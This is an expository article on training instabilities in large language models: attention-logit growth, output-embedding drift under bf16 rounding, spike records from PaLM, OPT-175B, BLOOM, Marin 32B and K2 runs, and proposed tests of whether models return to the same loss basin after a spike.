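Some instabilities build up in the weights themselves over thousands of steps. One begins in the attention layers, where a transformer scores how relevant each token is to another. The score, or attention logit, is the dot product of a query vector from one token and a key vector from the other, divided by the square root of the vectors' dimension. A softmax turns the scores into attention weights that add up to 1.

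If the query and key weights both double, the attention logits quadruple. Suppose two tokens' logits differ by 1, so that attention splits 73% to 27%. After one doubling, the difference is 4 and the split is 98% to 2%. After another, the difference is 16 and the second token receives about one nine-millionth of the attention.

Wortsman and colleagues reproduced this problem in small transformers by raising the learning rate. Every run whose largest attention logit exceeded 10,000 diverged. They predicted from the trend across model sizes that a 4.8-billion-parameter model would diverge at a learning rate of 0.01, and it did. They then tested whether large logits are harmful in themselves by forcing them on a 10-million-parameter network. Its loss worsened with logits of around 1,000. With logits of 10,000, its loss was higher than that of a model with no attention or hidden layers.

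The usual remedy, query–key normalization, rescales the queries and keys before the dot product, so larger weights no longer produce larger logits. Wortsman and colleagues used it to train a 1.2-billion-parameter model at a learning rate of 0.3.

The growth can return if the normalization includes learned multipliers. *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (2026) reports that during the development of a model for tabular data, these multipliers kept growing while the training loss stayed almost flat, and the gradient norm rose only later. The developers removed the multipliers. The weights can therefore change steadily while the loss barely moves, and that change would not disappear just because the loss recovered from a brief spike.

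### Fast spikes and delayed failures

The output layer can drift in a similar way. It holds one vector per vocabulary token, and the dot product of that vector with the network's final features h gives the token's logit. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues, October 2026) studies this layer and distinguishes fast spikes, after which the loss usually recovers, from "time-bomb" spikes, which come late in long runs and after which it doesn't.

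A 162-million-parameter model trained at high learning rates had fast loss spikes. A few tokens accounted for most of the rise in loss. In the most extreme case, the loss was 610 when the model had to complete the word "Commandery". Replacing the preceding token with a comma lowered the loss to 12.7. Ignoring the 0.2% of tokens with the highest loss removed the major spikes, but the model learned less well.

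Chen and colleagues also skipped every batch whose loss was more than seven standard deviations above the recent average, and restored the optimizer's state from one or two steps earlier. This only postponed the next spike, but the experiment doesn't show whether going back hundreds of steps would have worked.

The design of the network mattered more. These models had normalization layers without learned multipliers, and training produced fast spikes with all five random seeds. When Chen and colleagues added the multipliers, all five runs trained smoothly, although learned multipliers had caused trouble in the attention layers of the tabular model.

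Time-bomb spikes still occurred with the multipliers in place. In one comparison, two 404-million-parameter models had nearly the same loss for most of a 96-billion-token run. Then the loss of the model with the higher learning rate began to rise and never came back down. That model's output logits had been growing throughout the run.

### Why a harmless drift becomes harmful

Adam's rescaling causes part of that growth. As in the networks with slingshots, exact gradients sum to zero, so plain gradient descent would leave the average output vector, μ, unchanged. But Adam divides each gradient by its own √v. Suppose the gradients for one coordinate of three tokens' vectors are −2, 1 and 1, and the values of √v are 2, 0.5 and 1. The rescaled gradients are −1, 2 and 1. These average two-thirds instead of zero, and μ drifts if the imbalance persists.

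*Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (2026) notes that the average logit is μ·h, where μ is the mean output embedding and h is the final hidden state, so it can drift with μ. This shift is harmless in exact arithmetic.

In the bf16 format, however, rounding erases the small differences between large logits that determine the probabilities. Chen and colleagues give the example of two logits, 0 and 1, whose probabilities are 27% and 73%. Subtracting 1,025 from both should not change the probabilities. But neighboring bf16 numbers just above 1,024 are 8 apart, so −1,025 and −1,024 both round to −1,024, and the probabilities become equal. This rounding happens before the softmax collapse behind slingshots, which occurs when the computer calculates the loss from the logits.

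Chen and colleagues tested this explanation by varying only the precision of the output layer in 28-million-parameter models trained on 16 billion tokens. "Mixed" bf16 stores the layer's weights in float32 but multiplies in bf16. "Pure" bf16 also stores the weights and optimizer averages in bf16. The table shows how many runs failed, and a dash means no result was reported for that combination.

| Peak learning rate | float32 | Mixed bf16 | Pure bf16 |
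|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | – | – | 0 of 5 |
| 0.003 | – | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| 0.01 | – | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 0.03 | – | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 0.1 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

This is strong evidence that rounding turns the drift into a failure, because the logits also grew in the float32 runs. With pure bf16 at the highest rate, the corrected cross-entropy of Barron and colleagues delayed the failures, but all five runs still failed. That fits the explanation, since a better loss calculation can't recover differences that rounding has already removed from the logits.

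Stopping the drift prevents the spikes without extra precision. One method subtracts μ from every output vector after each step. Another, z-loss, adds a small penalty on log²Z, where Z is the sum of the exponentials of the logits. Shifting all the logits by c also shifts log Z by c, so the penalty keeps them from drifting far. Chen and colleagues propose training only the output layer with SGD and momentum, which doesn't rescale each gradient separately. All three methods prevented the time-bomb spikes in the precision experiments and kept the rounding error small. Weight decay delays these failures, and the experiments used none. They also used unusually high learning rates, so the same drift may take much longer to matter in an ordinary run.

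In exact arithmetic, the barrier test cannot detect drift in μ. Two networks that differ only by a common shift of their output vectors make identical predictions, as does every blend of them, so the barrier between them is zero however large the shift. But in bf16, one may train normally while the other is close to failure. Rounding could also create a false barrier, so an experimenter should subtract μ from each network's output vectors, or compute the logits in float32, before comparing the networks.

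The drift also limits how much restarting from a checkpoint can help. After 100,000 steps of steady drift, going back 500 steps undoes only 0.5% of it. The loss may return to its earlier level, but the output layer is still almost as close to the next failure as it was before the restart.

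## What do the training logs of large language models record?

Since 2022, several developers of large language models have published records of the spikes in their main training runs. The records show how often spikes occur at full scale, how long they last and what engineers do about them. They seldom show which solution a run would have reached if it had continued after a spike, because engineers often respond to a serious spike with a rollback. In a rollback, engineers restart from a checkpoint saved before the spike and discard the training done after that checkpoint.

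### PaLM and the search for bad data

Google reported in 2022 that the training loss of PaLM, its language model with 540 billion parameters, had spiked about 20 times. The spikes came at irregular intervals, sometimes late in training, even though the engineers clipped large gradients. The smaller PaLM models had no spikes. After each spike, the engineers restarted from a checkpoint about 100 steps before it and skipped 200 to 500 batches, including those seen just before and during the spike. The loss did not spike again at the same point.

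The skipped batches caused spikes only in combination with a particular state of the network. When the PaLM team trained on the batches surrounding a spike from a different, earlier checkpoint, the loss did not spike. The success of skipping batches therefore does not show that the data were bad on their own, although *HITY Protocol*, a workshop text that summarizes the run, associates the spikes with particular batches.

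The final PaLM model is weak evidence that loss spikes are harmless. Its training was restarted from checkpoints saved before the spikes, so its weights don't show what the spikes would have done.

### OPT-175B and BLOOM

Meta's OPT-175B, with 175 billion parameters, had a more troubled training run. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) report in *OPT* that training repeatedly diverged, meaning that the loss rose and training could not continue normally, but they don't say how many times. The number of restarts doesn't show this either, because hardware failures alone led to at least 35 manual restarts and an estimated 70 or more automatic ones in two months. *opt 175b*, a set of notes on the project's public logbook, estimates that the job was running only 52% to 59% of the time.

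OPT-175B kept its weights in FP16, a 16-bit number format that cannot represent values above about 65,500 and rounds very small gradients to zero. To keep small gradients from being lost this way, the training software multiplies the loss by a scale factor, which it reduces whenever a number overflows. Divergences tended to coincide with this factor falling sharply toward zero and with a jump in the size of the last layer's activations. The engineers responded by lowering the learning rate and restarting the run. They chose restart points where the factor was still at least 1 and after which the activations would shrink.

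Zhang and colleagues also tried other remedies during the run. Stricter gradient clipping helped early on. Plain SGD soon stopped making progress, so they returned to AdamW. Resetting the scale factor ended some divergences but not others. The learning-rate changes clearly affected the validation loss, so even if they had continued a diverging branch, comparing it with the final model would not have separated the effect of the divergence from that of the lower learning rate.

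The BigScience research collaboration trained BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, from March to July 2022 with hardly any trouble. Bekman and Foreman (2024), in *Understanding Training Loss Patterns*, report a single spike, from which the loss recovered in 200 steps. Earlier attempts to train a 104-billion-parameter model had diverged repeatedly. In one of them, the loss took about 2,000 steps to recover from a spike at step 11,500.

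Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training* attributes the earlier failures mainly to FP16. BLOOM used bf16, which rounds more coarsely but covers the same range as float32, so overflow is much less likely. The team had also switched to cleaner data and added a normalization layer after the token embeddings. *Avoiding, Recovering From and Understanding Instabilities*, a chapter of the same handbook as Bekman and Foreman's account, adds that the default initial weights had been far too large for the 104-billion-parameter model. Because so many things changed, the two records can't show which change made BLOOM's training more stable.

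### How long the loss stays high

Bekman and Foreman sort spikes by whether the loss recovers quickly, slowly or not fully. A 13-billion-parameter forerunner of BLOOM had many spikes, some of them huge, but recovered quickly from all of them. In one of the attempts to train a 104-billion-parameter model, the loss started to recover from a spike and then diverged.

The 80-billion-parameter model IDEFICS had both slow and incomplete recoveries. It trained on a mixture of two datasets, and sometimes the loss spiked on only one of them, which suggests that only some of the model's abilities were disturbed. A loss curve averaged over both datasets would hide this difference.

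*Every FLOP Counts* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a report on Ant Group's Ling models, also distinguishes spikes by duration. Narrow spikes last only a few steps and have little effect on performance. Wide spikes last longer and can disrupt training so badly that benchmark scores fall almost to the level of random guessing.

The larger model, Ling-Plus, is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. It therefore uses only 28.8 billion of its 290 billion parameters for each token. Zeng and colleagues found that the large gradients of a wide spike can upset the balance between experts, and that the imbalance then tends to grow. A spike could therefore have a lasting effect if the loss recovers but the router still divides tokens among the experts differently than before. Comparing how the router assigns the same tokens before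 and after a wide spike would test this.

When the Ling team's software detected a spike, it skipped the update and returned the data to the pool for a later batch. If the spike persisted, the software also lowered the learning rate for that step. The resulting run had no wide spikes and no divergence.

In Chen and colleagues' small models, skipping batches only postponed the instability. Ling-Plus was also trained with a normalized output layer and a penalty on large router scores, so skipping may not fully explain its stability.

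### A spike that left Marin 32B on a worse plateau

Marin, an open research lab, documented a spike from which the loss never fully recovered. Its 32-billion-parameter model had many more spikes than its earlier 8-billion-parameter one, but at first the loss recovered quickly each time. Some outside observers told the team that the run was doomed, while others said that spikes were fine as long as the model recovered quickly and stayed on course. Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) dates the start of the persistent spikes to around step 70,000.

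The model then had what the Marin team calls the "Bad Spike." The spike was small in absolute terms and the loss came down again, but it settled on a higher plateau than before, and the team could not explain why. The same model had recovered from many other spikes, so a spike's height is a poor guide to its consequences.

By then the team had already tried several remedies, and it went on to try more.

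| Starting step | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 56,400 | limit on the gradient norm lowered from 1.0 to 0.2 | spikes continued |
| about 72,200 | unusually large optimizer updates clipped | spikes continued, perhaps less severe |
| before 80,000 | steps with unusually large updates skipped | spikes continued |
| 80,000 | update history rebuilt from the last good checkpoint | stable for a few thousand steps, then spikes |
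| 80,000 | AdamW replaced with Muon | spiked slightly later, then the loss kept rising |
| 80,000 | query–key normalization added | spikes disappeared |

In the logs, unusually large updates always came before jumps in the gradient norm, and loss spikes typically followed those jumps. This made update clipping look promising, but it did not remove the spikes, so the large updates may have been an early symptom of a problem elsewhere. The test was imperfect because the team accidentally left clipping off for part of the time between steps 74,000 and 80,000, when the instability became worse.

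Muon is a newer optimizer that does not divide each weight's update by a running average of squared gradients. Marin switched to it and kept the weights the model had already learned, but the switch failed. Because of this failure, and because the rebuilt history had worked only briefly, Marin concluded that the problem lay in the attention layers and not in the optimizer's state.

The remedy that worked was query–key normalization, which keeps attention scores from growing with the weights. The team added it to the checkpoint from step 80,000, kept the optimizer's averages and warmed up the learning rate again over 1,000 steps. The loss jumped at first, then caught up after about 6.5 billion tokens according to Marin's report on the spikes, or about 10 billion according to its later retrospective. At about 33.6 million tokens per step, this took only 200 to 300 steps.

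The loss recovered during the warmup, when the low learning rate temporarily reduced it. It dipped below its previous level before settling slightly below that level. The model then trained for another 80,000 steps without spikes.

The quick recovery suggests that the model kept most of what it had learned, but it doesn't show that the network returned to its old solution. Adding normalization changes the function that a given set of weights computes, and therefore the loss landscape. A barrier measured between the old and new weights would depend on whether the experimenter evaluated them with the normalization.

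Query–key normalization fixed the instability, which suggests that growing attention scores caused it. Wortsman and colleagues reproduced the same problem in small transformers. But normalization may not be the only solution. Marin's peak learning rate was 0.0007, more than four times what *K2-Horizon* used for a 32-billion-parameter model that trained stably, though with a different batch size and design. Marin leaves open whether better settings would have made the normalization unnecessary.

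### Counting the spikes that engineers discarded

*K2-Horizon* is the most detailed of these records because it also counts spikes on the branches that engineers abandoned. It covers six models and measures how far the loss rises above its recent level with

z = (loss − m) / (1.4826 × MAD)

Here m is the median loss over a window of recent steps that covers 1% of the run, and MAD is the median distance of the losses in that window from their rolling medians. A spike starts when z exceeds 5 and ends once z has stayed below 2 for three steps. In one example, a loss of 1.07 against a usual level of 0.89 gave a z of about 15, so one unit of z was about 0.012 and a rise of only 0.06 would have counted as a spike. This low threshold produces much higher counts than teams get when they pick out spikes by eye.

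The 375-billion-parameter model trained in two phases with different data mixtures. "Kept" spikes are those on the path that led to the final model. A rollback here means going back more than 250 steps, the usual interval between checkpoints.

| Run | Spikes kept | Spikes discarded | Share discarded | Share of all spikes in first 40% of run | Rollbacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 65 | 2 | 3% | 91% | 3 |
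| 3.7B | 225 | 1 | 0.4% | 46% | 1 |
| 7B | 403 | 106 | 21% | 43% | 43 |
| 32B | 100 | 5 | 5% | 52% | 13 |
| 36B | 30 | 3 | 9% | 67% | 5 |
| 375B, phase 1 | 83 | 184 | 69% | 49% | 29 |
| 375B, phase 2 | 71 | 38 | 35% | 62% | 11 |

Size alone does not explain the differences. The 7-billion-parameter model had more spikes than any other, and its longest rollback discarded 22,124 steps, or about 440 billion tokens of training.

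The data alone don't explain the spikes either. The 7B and 32B models saw the same batches in the same order, but the 7B model had 509 spikes and the 32B model had 105. The 3.7B and 36B models also shared their batches, and had 226 and 33 spikes respectively. This agrees with PaLM's replay test, in which the same data caused a spike in one state of the network but not in another. Checking whether the models in each pair spiked at the same steps would show how much the data contributed.

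In most of these runs, the first 40% of training contained only moderately more than 40% of the spikes, the share expected if spikes were spread evenly. The exception was the smallest model, which was also the only one whose learning rate decayed during pre-training. *K2-Horizon* suggests that the other models kept spiking because their learning rates stayed at the peak. This is plausible, since a higher learning rate lowers the curvature at which training becomes unstable. But the smallest model also had a smaller vocabulary and far less training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the learning rate.

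Later training of the 375B model gives some further support. The learning rate fell to a tenth of its peak and stayed there. Over 57,000 steps, the final path had twelve spikes, most of them barely above the threshold, and the engineers needed only three rollbacks. However, the data and the length of the training texts also changed during this stage.

### Almost no warning from the gradient norm

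A reliable warning would let engineers save a checkpoint and prepare a comparison run before a spike. *K2-Horizon* tested whether the gradient norm provides such a warning, using a statistical model that controlled for recent spikes and restarts. When the logarithm of the gradient norm was one standard deviation higher than usual over the previous ten steps, the odds of a spike starting were 1.9 times as high in phase 1 and 1.8 times as high in phase 2. Higher norms 11 to 100 steps earlier had no measurable effect on the odds.

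In phase 1, spikes started on roughly 0.1% of steps. By this estimate, even a rise of three standard deviations in the norm would increase the chance to only about 0.7% per step. *K2-Horizon* points out that the rise may also be part of the spike itself. Marin's observation that large gradients often came before a spike is compatible with this result, because large gradients can also occur many times without a spike.

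### What rollbacks remove from the record

Rollbacks make loss spikes look safer in the final training log than they are. Suppose a run has 100 spikes, and the loss would recover after 80 of them but settle at a higher level after the other 20. If the engineers roll back those 20, the final log shows only the 80 spikes that recovered. The risk of lasting harm estimated from that log would be zero instead of 20%.

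The software that monitored the 375B model's loss selected spikes in a similar way. The usual loss at the time was around 0.9, and the software triggered a restart when the loss stayed above 0.97 for ten steps in a row and exceeded 1.2 at least once. Short spikes could avoid a restart however high they were. Half the phase-1 spikes on the final path lasted four steps or fewer, although the tallest reached a z of about 950. The final path therefore provides much more evidence about narrow spikes than about wide ones.

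One of the discarded spikes began at step 84,114 in phase 1. The loss rose from about 0.9 to 5.4 and stayed above 2 for 151 steps. It was still higher than usual when the branch ended at step 84,547. The engineers restarted training from step 82,001, and the new branch passed through the same steps without a spike. Nobody continued the old branch, so it is unknown whether it would have recovered, and in which basin.

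Not every discarded spike would have caused lasting harm. BLOOM recovered by itself from a spike that lasted 200 steps, far longer than the ten steps that could trigger a restart of the 375B model. The count of 184 discarded spikes in phase 1 also includes repeated attempts at the same stretch of training. After the engineers got past the spikes near step 199,540, others appeared further on. Near step 200,520, the run restarted more than forty times from the checkpoint at step 200,500 and got through only after a rollback to step 200,000. The 69% is therefore a share of recorded spikes, and the share of separate problems may well be lower.

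These repeated attempts also resemble sibling runs. If a new branch used the same batches in the same order, it differed from the old one only by small rounding errors, which arise because parallel hardware doesn't always add numbers in the same order. One branch then spiked and the other did not, at the same learning rate. Continuing both until their losses settled would give a much cleaner comparison than the OPT-175B rollbacks, where engineers also lowered the learning rate.

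### Large runs without spikes

Some recent runs have needed no such repairs. In February 2026, Arcee AI reported that all three of its Trinity models had finished training with zero loss spikes. It trained the two smaller models on 10 trillion tokens each and Trinity Large, a mixture-of-experts model, on 17 trillion. The published loss curve for Trinity Large is unsmoothed, so averaging could not have hidden short spikes.

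Arcee used Muon from the start, whereas Marin switched to it only after the trouble began. This fits the view that an outdated running average in Adam's denominator causes many spikes, but the Trinity models also differ from the others in design and data. A count of zero spikes also depends on how a spike is defined. A rise of 0.06 that lasts one step may be hard to see on a full-length loss curve, but could count as a spike under *K2-Horizon*'s method.

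Large-scale training can therefore reach a good solution without visible spikes. Spikes may still affect which solution a model reaches, and testing this would require training the same model with and without them.

### Changes that the loss curve misses or misattributes

The training loss can also change permanently without any damage to the network. Near step 190,000 of a later stage, Marin's training loss shifted to a new level and stayed there, while the loss on held-out text did not change. The team traced the shift to its method of shuffling the data, which had placed similar texts close together. It restarted from step 160,000 with a better shuffle and a cleaner selection of mathematical texts, and the shift disappeared. A lasting change in training loss therefore does not by itself show that a spike moved the model to a worse solution. The loss on a fixed set of held-out text is a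 better check.

A model's measured behavior can also change sharply while its training loss looks normal. *K2-Horizon* reports that during later training of the 3.7B model, scores fell by about 28 percentage points on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and by about 15 points on the mathematics test GSM8K. The loss did not spike at the time, and both scores had recovered by the next checkpoint the team tested. Researchers who check only the loss after a spike could miss a similar change.

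A recovered loss doesn't show which basin a model is in. Finding out requires saved weights from both the spiking branch and the branch that replaced it. Most teams keep only the branch that led to the final model, but the developers of the earlier K2-65B released matching checkpoints from both sides of two major spikes, as *K2 Spike 2* documents.

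## Does a language model return to the same place after a spike?

K2-65B, a language model with 65 billion parameters, had two major loss spikes while training on 1.4 trillion tokens. LLM360 (2024), which built the model, released weights from each spiking branch and from the branch that replaced it, so anyone can compare the networks themselves as well as their loss curves.

### The paired checkpoints of K2-65B

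In *LLM360 K2*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2025) saved 360 numbered checkpoints during the main stage of training, roughly 4 billion tokens apart. The first spike began after checkpoint 160 and lasted about 34 checkpoints, or 9% of that stage. They restarted from checkpoint 160, and training went normally until a second spike began at checkpoint 186 and lasted about 8 checkpoints. They say they let training continue after each spike so that others could study it.

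LLM360 also published benchmark evaluations of the spike checkpoints, but the release leaves comparisons of the weights to other researchers.

The pairs are close to what the sibling test requires. Checkpoint 178, for example, has a spiking version and a normal version, both descended from checkpoint 160. An experimenter could measure the loss barrier between the two versions on held-out text without further training, and a barrier near zero would rule out a basin hop.

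A high barrier would be harder to interpret. The checkpoints LLM360 lists for the first spike end at 178, about halfway through the spike, so the spiking network may not have settled into any solution. Someone would have to continue training that branch until its loss settled, which requires the optimizer's running averages as well as the weights. The sequence of training data is public, so the branch could at least continue on the same text as the normal one.

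The pairs also lack a control run. Training one from checkpoint 160 to 178, without a spike but with the data in a different order, would take about 5% of the original run's computation.

### Twins that differ by one row of text

A much smaller experiment shows what to expect from such a control. Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, trained 32 language models with 124 million parameters each, using eight random seeds. For each seed, they trained one unmodified model and three copies. In each copy, they replaced one of the 256 rows of text in the batch at step 200 of 9,536 with a passage about a real person, a passage about an invented person, or random characters. The copies were bit-for-bit identical until that step, and training added no randomness afterward.

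They then measured the loss at 21 points on the line between each changed copy and its unmodified counterpart. For comparison, they did the same between unmodified models trained from different seeds.

| Measure at the end of training | Changed copy and its twin | Models from different seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between the weights | 235 | 533 |
| Loss barrier | 0.148 | 4.93 |
| Similarity of activations, neuron by neuron | 0.82 to 0.96 | about 0 |
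| Similarity of activations, ignoring neuron order | 0.94 to 1.00 | 0.88 to 0.99 |

Changing one row of text left two copies almost half as far apart as models trained from different seeds, but the loss barrier between them was only 3% as high. Speck and Shepard conclude that the change moved the model within its basin. The barrier is small but not zero, at about a hundred times the typical difference in final loss between a copy and its twin. The barrier between models from different seeds is probably inflated, because Speck and Shepard did not match the neurons, and the last two rows of the table suggest that those models learned similar features in different arrangements.

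The distance between the weights of a copy and its twin grew from 1.4 after 50 steps to about 9 after 100 steps and about 220 by the middle of training. Meanwhile, the difference in training loss peaked at about 0.01 roughly 100 steps after the change and then fell to about 0.0015. The content of the row hardly mattered, since random characters led to almost the same distance and barrier as ordinary prose.

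These loss differences also suggest that no large spike affected only one twin, at least at the 26 steps for which Speck and Shepard report them. The average difference over the eight seeds never exceeded 0.015 at those steps. If a spike had raised one twin's loss by 1, the average would have risen by about 0.125.

A large distance between the weights in a K2-65B pair would therefore not be evidence that the spike had a lasting effect, because small differences between the branches could produce it without any spike. Neuron-by-neuron similarity would be more useful. If it stayed high, the spike had not reordered the neurons, and any barrier would need another explanation.

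The control is about 500 times smaller than K2-65B, and its twins separated 2% of the way through training, whereas K2-65B's branches separated after 44% of the main stage. If language models settle into a basin early, as image classifiers do, ordinary randomness should create an even lower barrier between branches that separate later. A barrier of several units would then suggest an effect of the spike, though only a control at the same scale could confirm this.

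### The two runs that spiked in PolyPythias

Comparing repeated training runs can show whether models that spike end up unusual. In *PolyPythias*, Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) studied ten runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. Runs at the same size used the same settings but different initial weights and data orders.

Only two of the fifty runs were outliers, which the researchers defined as having a final accuracy more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. Both were 410-million-parameter models that did worse than the others, and they were the only two runs with loss spikes. If spikes and final accuracy were unrelated, there would be a 1 in 45 chance that the two spiking runs among the ten of that size were also the two outliers.

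To look for the cause, van der Wal and colleagues summarized each checkpoint with statistics of its weights, such as their norm, variance and singular values. The singular values measure how strongly a weight matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. A statistical model then sorted the checkpoints into five states. Stable runs passed through the states in order. The two outliers skipped a state in which the norm and variance normally fall, and their singular values became more spread out instead. This spread later collapsed, at about the time that accuracy dropped sharply, and the runs returned to an earlier state.

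The weights of the two outliers became unusual long before their accuracy fell, so the spikes may have been a symptom of a slower change, just as attention scores can grow for thousands of steps before the loss rises. Testing this would require checking whether the weights became unusual before the spikes. The weight statistics were not a practical warning, since van der Wal and colleagues could reliably predict a run's final accuracy only after 120,000 of its 143,000 steps.

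Interpolating between a spiking run and a stable one would not show whether the spike moved the model to a different solution, because separately initialized models have a high loss barrier between them even without a spike. Such models also give different answers. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement on multiple-choice questions on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and runs of the same size typically scored only about 0.5 at the end of training.

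These models are still good candidates for a sibling test, because checkpoints are available every 1,000 steps and even a complete run takes only about 1/700 of the computation K2-65B needed.

Larger and more specialized models can also end up worse after a spike, as Marin 32B did when its loss settled at a higher level. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) describes "irreversible steps" in the training loss of MIST, a chemistry model, after which the loss did not recover with further training. The steps occurred with several data orders, so a single bad batch is an unlikely cause. They did not occur in models with fewer than ten layers. Stronger weight decay only delayed them, while a much lower learning rate prevented them but led to a higher final loss.

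MIST clearly did not return to its earlier solution after such a step, though it may have stayed in the same basin.

### An odd checkpoint in Pythia-1B

A model's weights can look abnormal at one checkpoint without any known spike. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied how the output layer, which turns the network's internal features into scores for each token, develops during training. They found such a checkpoint near step 116,000 of the one-billion-parameter model Pythia-1B.

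They built a single compressed description of this layer across 32 checkpoints. It captured about 86% of the variation in the weights overall, but only 75.5% at step 116,000. They also estimated the layer at step 113,000 by blending its weights from steps 102,000 and 116,000, but this captured only 36% of the variation. Similar tests at six earlier steps showed no such irregularity.

In another test, they found what they call a "spike" at step 116,000, though not in training loss. They passed the internal features from one checkpoint through the output layer of another and measured the loss, which was unusually high when the output layer came from step 116,000. None of the eight sets of features came from that step, so the test shows a mismatch between checkpoints, not how well the model itself was performing. The same test on Pythia-160M, a smaller model, showed no spike there.

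Such a mismatch can arise even when the model's function has not changed. Just before the output layer, Pythia multiplies each feature by a learned number called a gain. If a feature's gain is 2 and its output weight is 3, their product is 6. A gain of 1 and an output weight of 6 give the same product, but combining the first gain with the second output weight gives 12. He and colleagues point out that their swaps between checkpoints depend on how the model divides the scale between the gains and the output weights.

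Pythia-1B's loss at steps 115,000, 116,000 and 117,000 would show whether its performance changed. Comparing its output layer at steps 115,000 and 117,000 would show whether the anomaly at step 116,000 lasted. If the two versions closely resembled each other, either the layer had returned to its earlier state within 1,000 steps or the checkpoint at step 116,000 was faulty. Without these checks, the anomaly is not evidence that a loss spike moved the model.

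### What checkpoint averaging can show

Developers sometimes average the weights of several checkpoints from the same run, which works well only if the loss is low in the region between them. For example, if a model has a single weight x and its loss is x², checkpoints at 1 and −1 average to 0, which is the minimum. If the loss is (x² − 1)² instead, both checkpoints are at minima, but their average is at a local maximum.

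Five of the six *K2-Horizon* models kept their learning rate at its peak until the end of pre-training. As a substitute for lowering it, the team averaged the last few checkpoints, which were thousands of steps apart, and started the next stage from the average. If a spike between those checkpoints had moved the model across a high loss barrier, the average should have been much worse than the individual checkpoints.

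The argument depends on whether a spike occurred between the averaged checkpoints. *K2-Horizon* gives spike totals for each run, which are not enough to determine this but can be used to estimate it. The last column of the table gives the estimate, assuming that the spikes on each final path were spread evenly over the run.

| Model | Checkpoints averaged | Steps from first to last | Expected spikes between them |
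|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7B | 4 | 12,000 | 2.5 |
| 7B | 4 | 12,000 | 4.4 |
| 32B | 6 | 25,000 | 2.3 |
| 36B | 6 | 25,000 | 0.7 |
| 375B | 4 | 4,500 | 1.3 |

The 7B model is the most promising case, but because spikes cluster, even its 12,000 steps may have contained none. The team has published its training logs, where anyone can look up the spikes.

The 375B model offers the best evidence that averaging worked. Its training loss averaged 0.98 at the end of pre-training and 0.81 over the first 100 steps after the checkpoints were combined. The learning rate was still below a tenth of its peak during those 100 steps, so the model could hardly have recovered from a large increase in loss. The next stage used different data and longer texts, so comparing the two losses can't reveal a small barrier, but a barrier of several units would have been obvious.

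This result makes it unlikely that high barriers separated that model's last four checkpoints. It is evidence about spikes only if the logs record one between steps 235,500 and 240,000 of the second phase. Even then, it might apply only to brief spikes, because the engineers rolled back many of the longer ones. Averaging can fail when a run jumps between solutions, as it did for Sadrtdinov and colleagues' cycling image classifier.

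### Comparisons that are still missing

The *K2-Horizon* checkpoints also allow a more direct test. An experimenter could take one released checkpoint from before a logged spike and one from after it, then measure the loss along the straight line between their weights. Two checkpoints equally far apart in a calm stretch of the same run would serve as a control. This requires no training, though it would not replace a sibling test.

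Such tests should cover spikes of different lengths. Engineers training *K2-V2* (2025), the predecessor of *K2-Horizon*, rolled back only for wide, harmful spikes, so the path to the final model is again best suited to testing narrow ones. The wide spikes are on discarded branches, and developers would have to continue training some of those branches to learn where they lead.

Bai and colleagues distinguish four kinds of spike. Measuring barriers for several spikes of each kind would show whether a model whose loss fully recovers has usually returned to the same basin, and whether a model with lasting damage has usually moved to another one.
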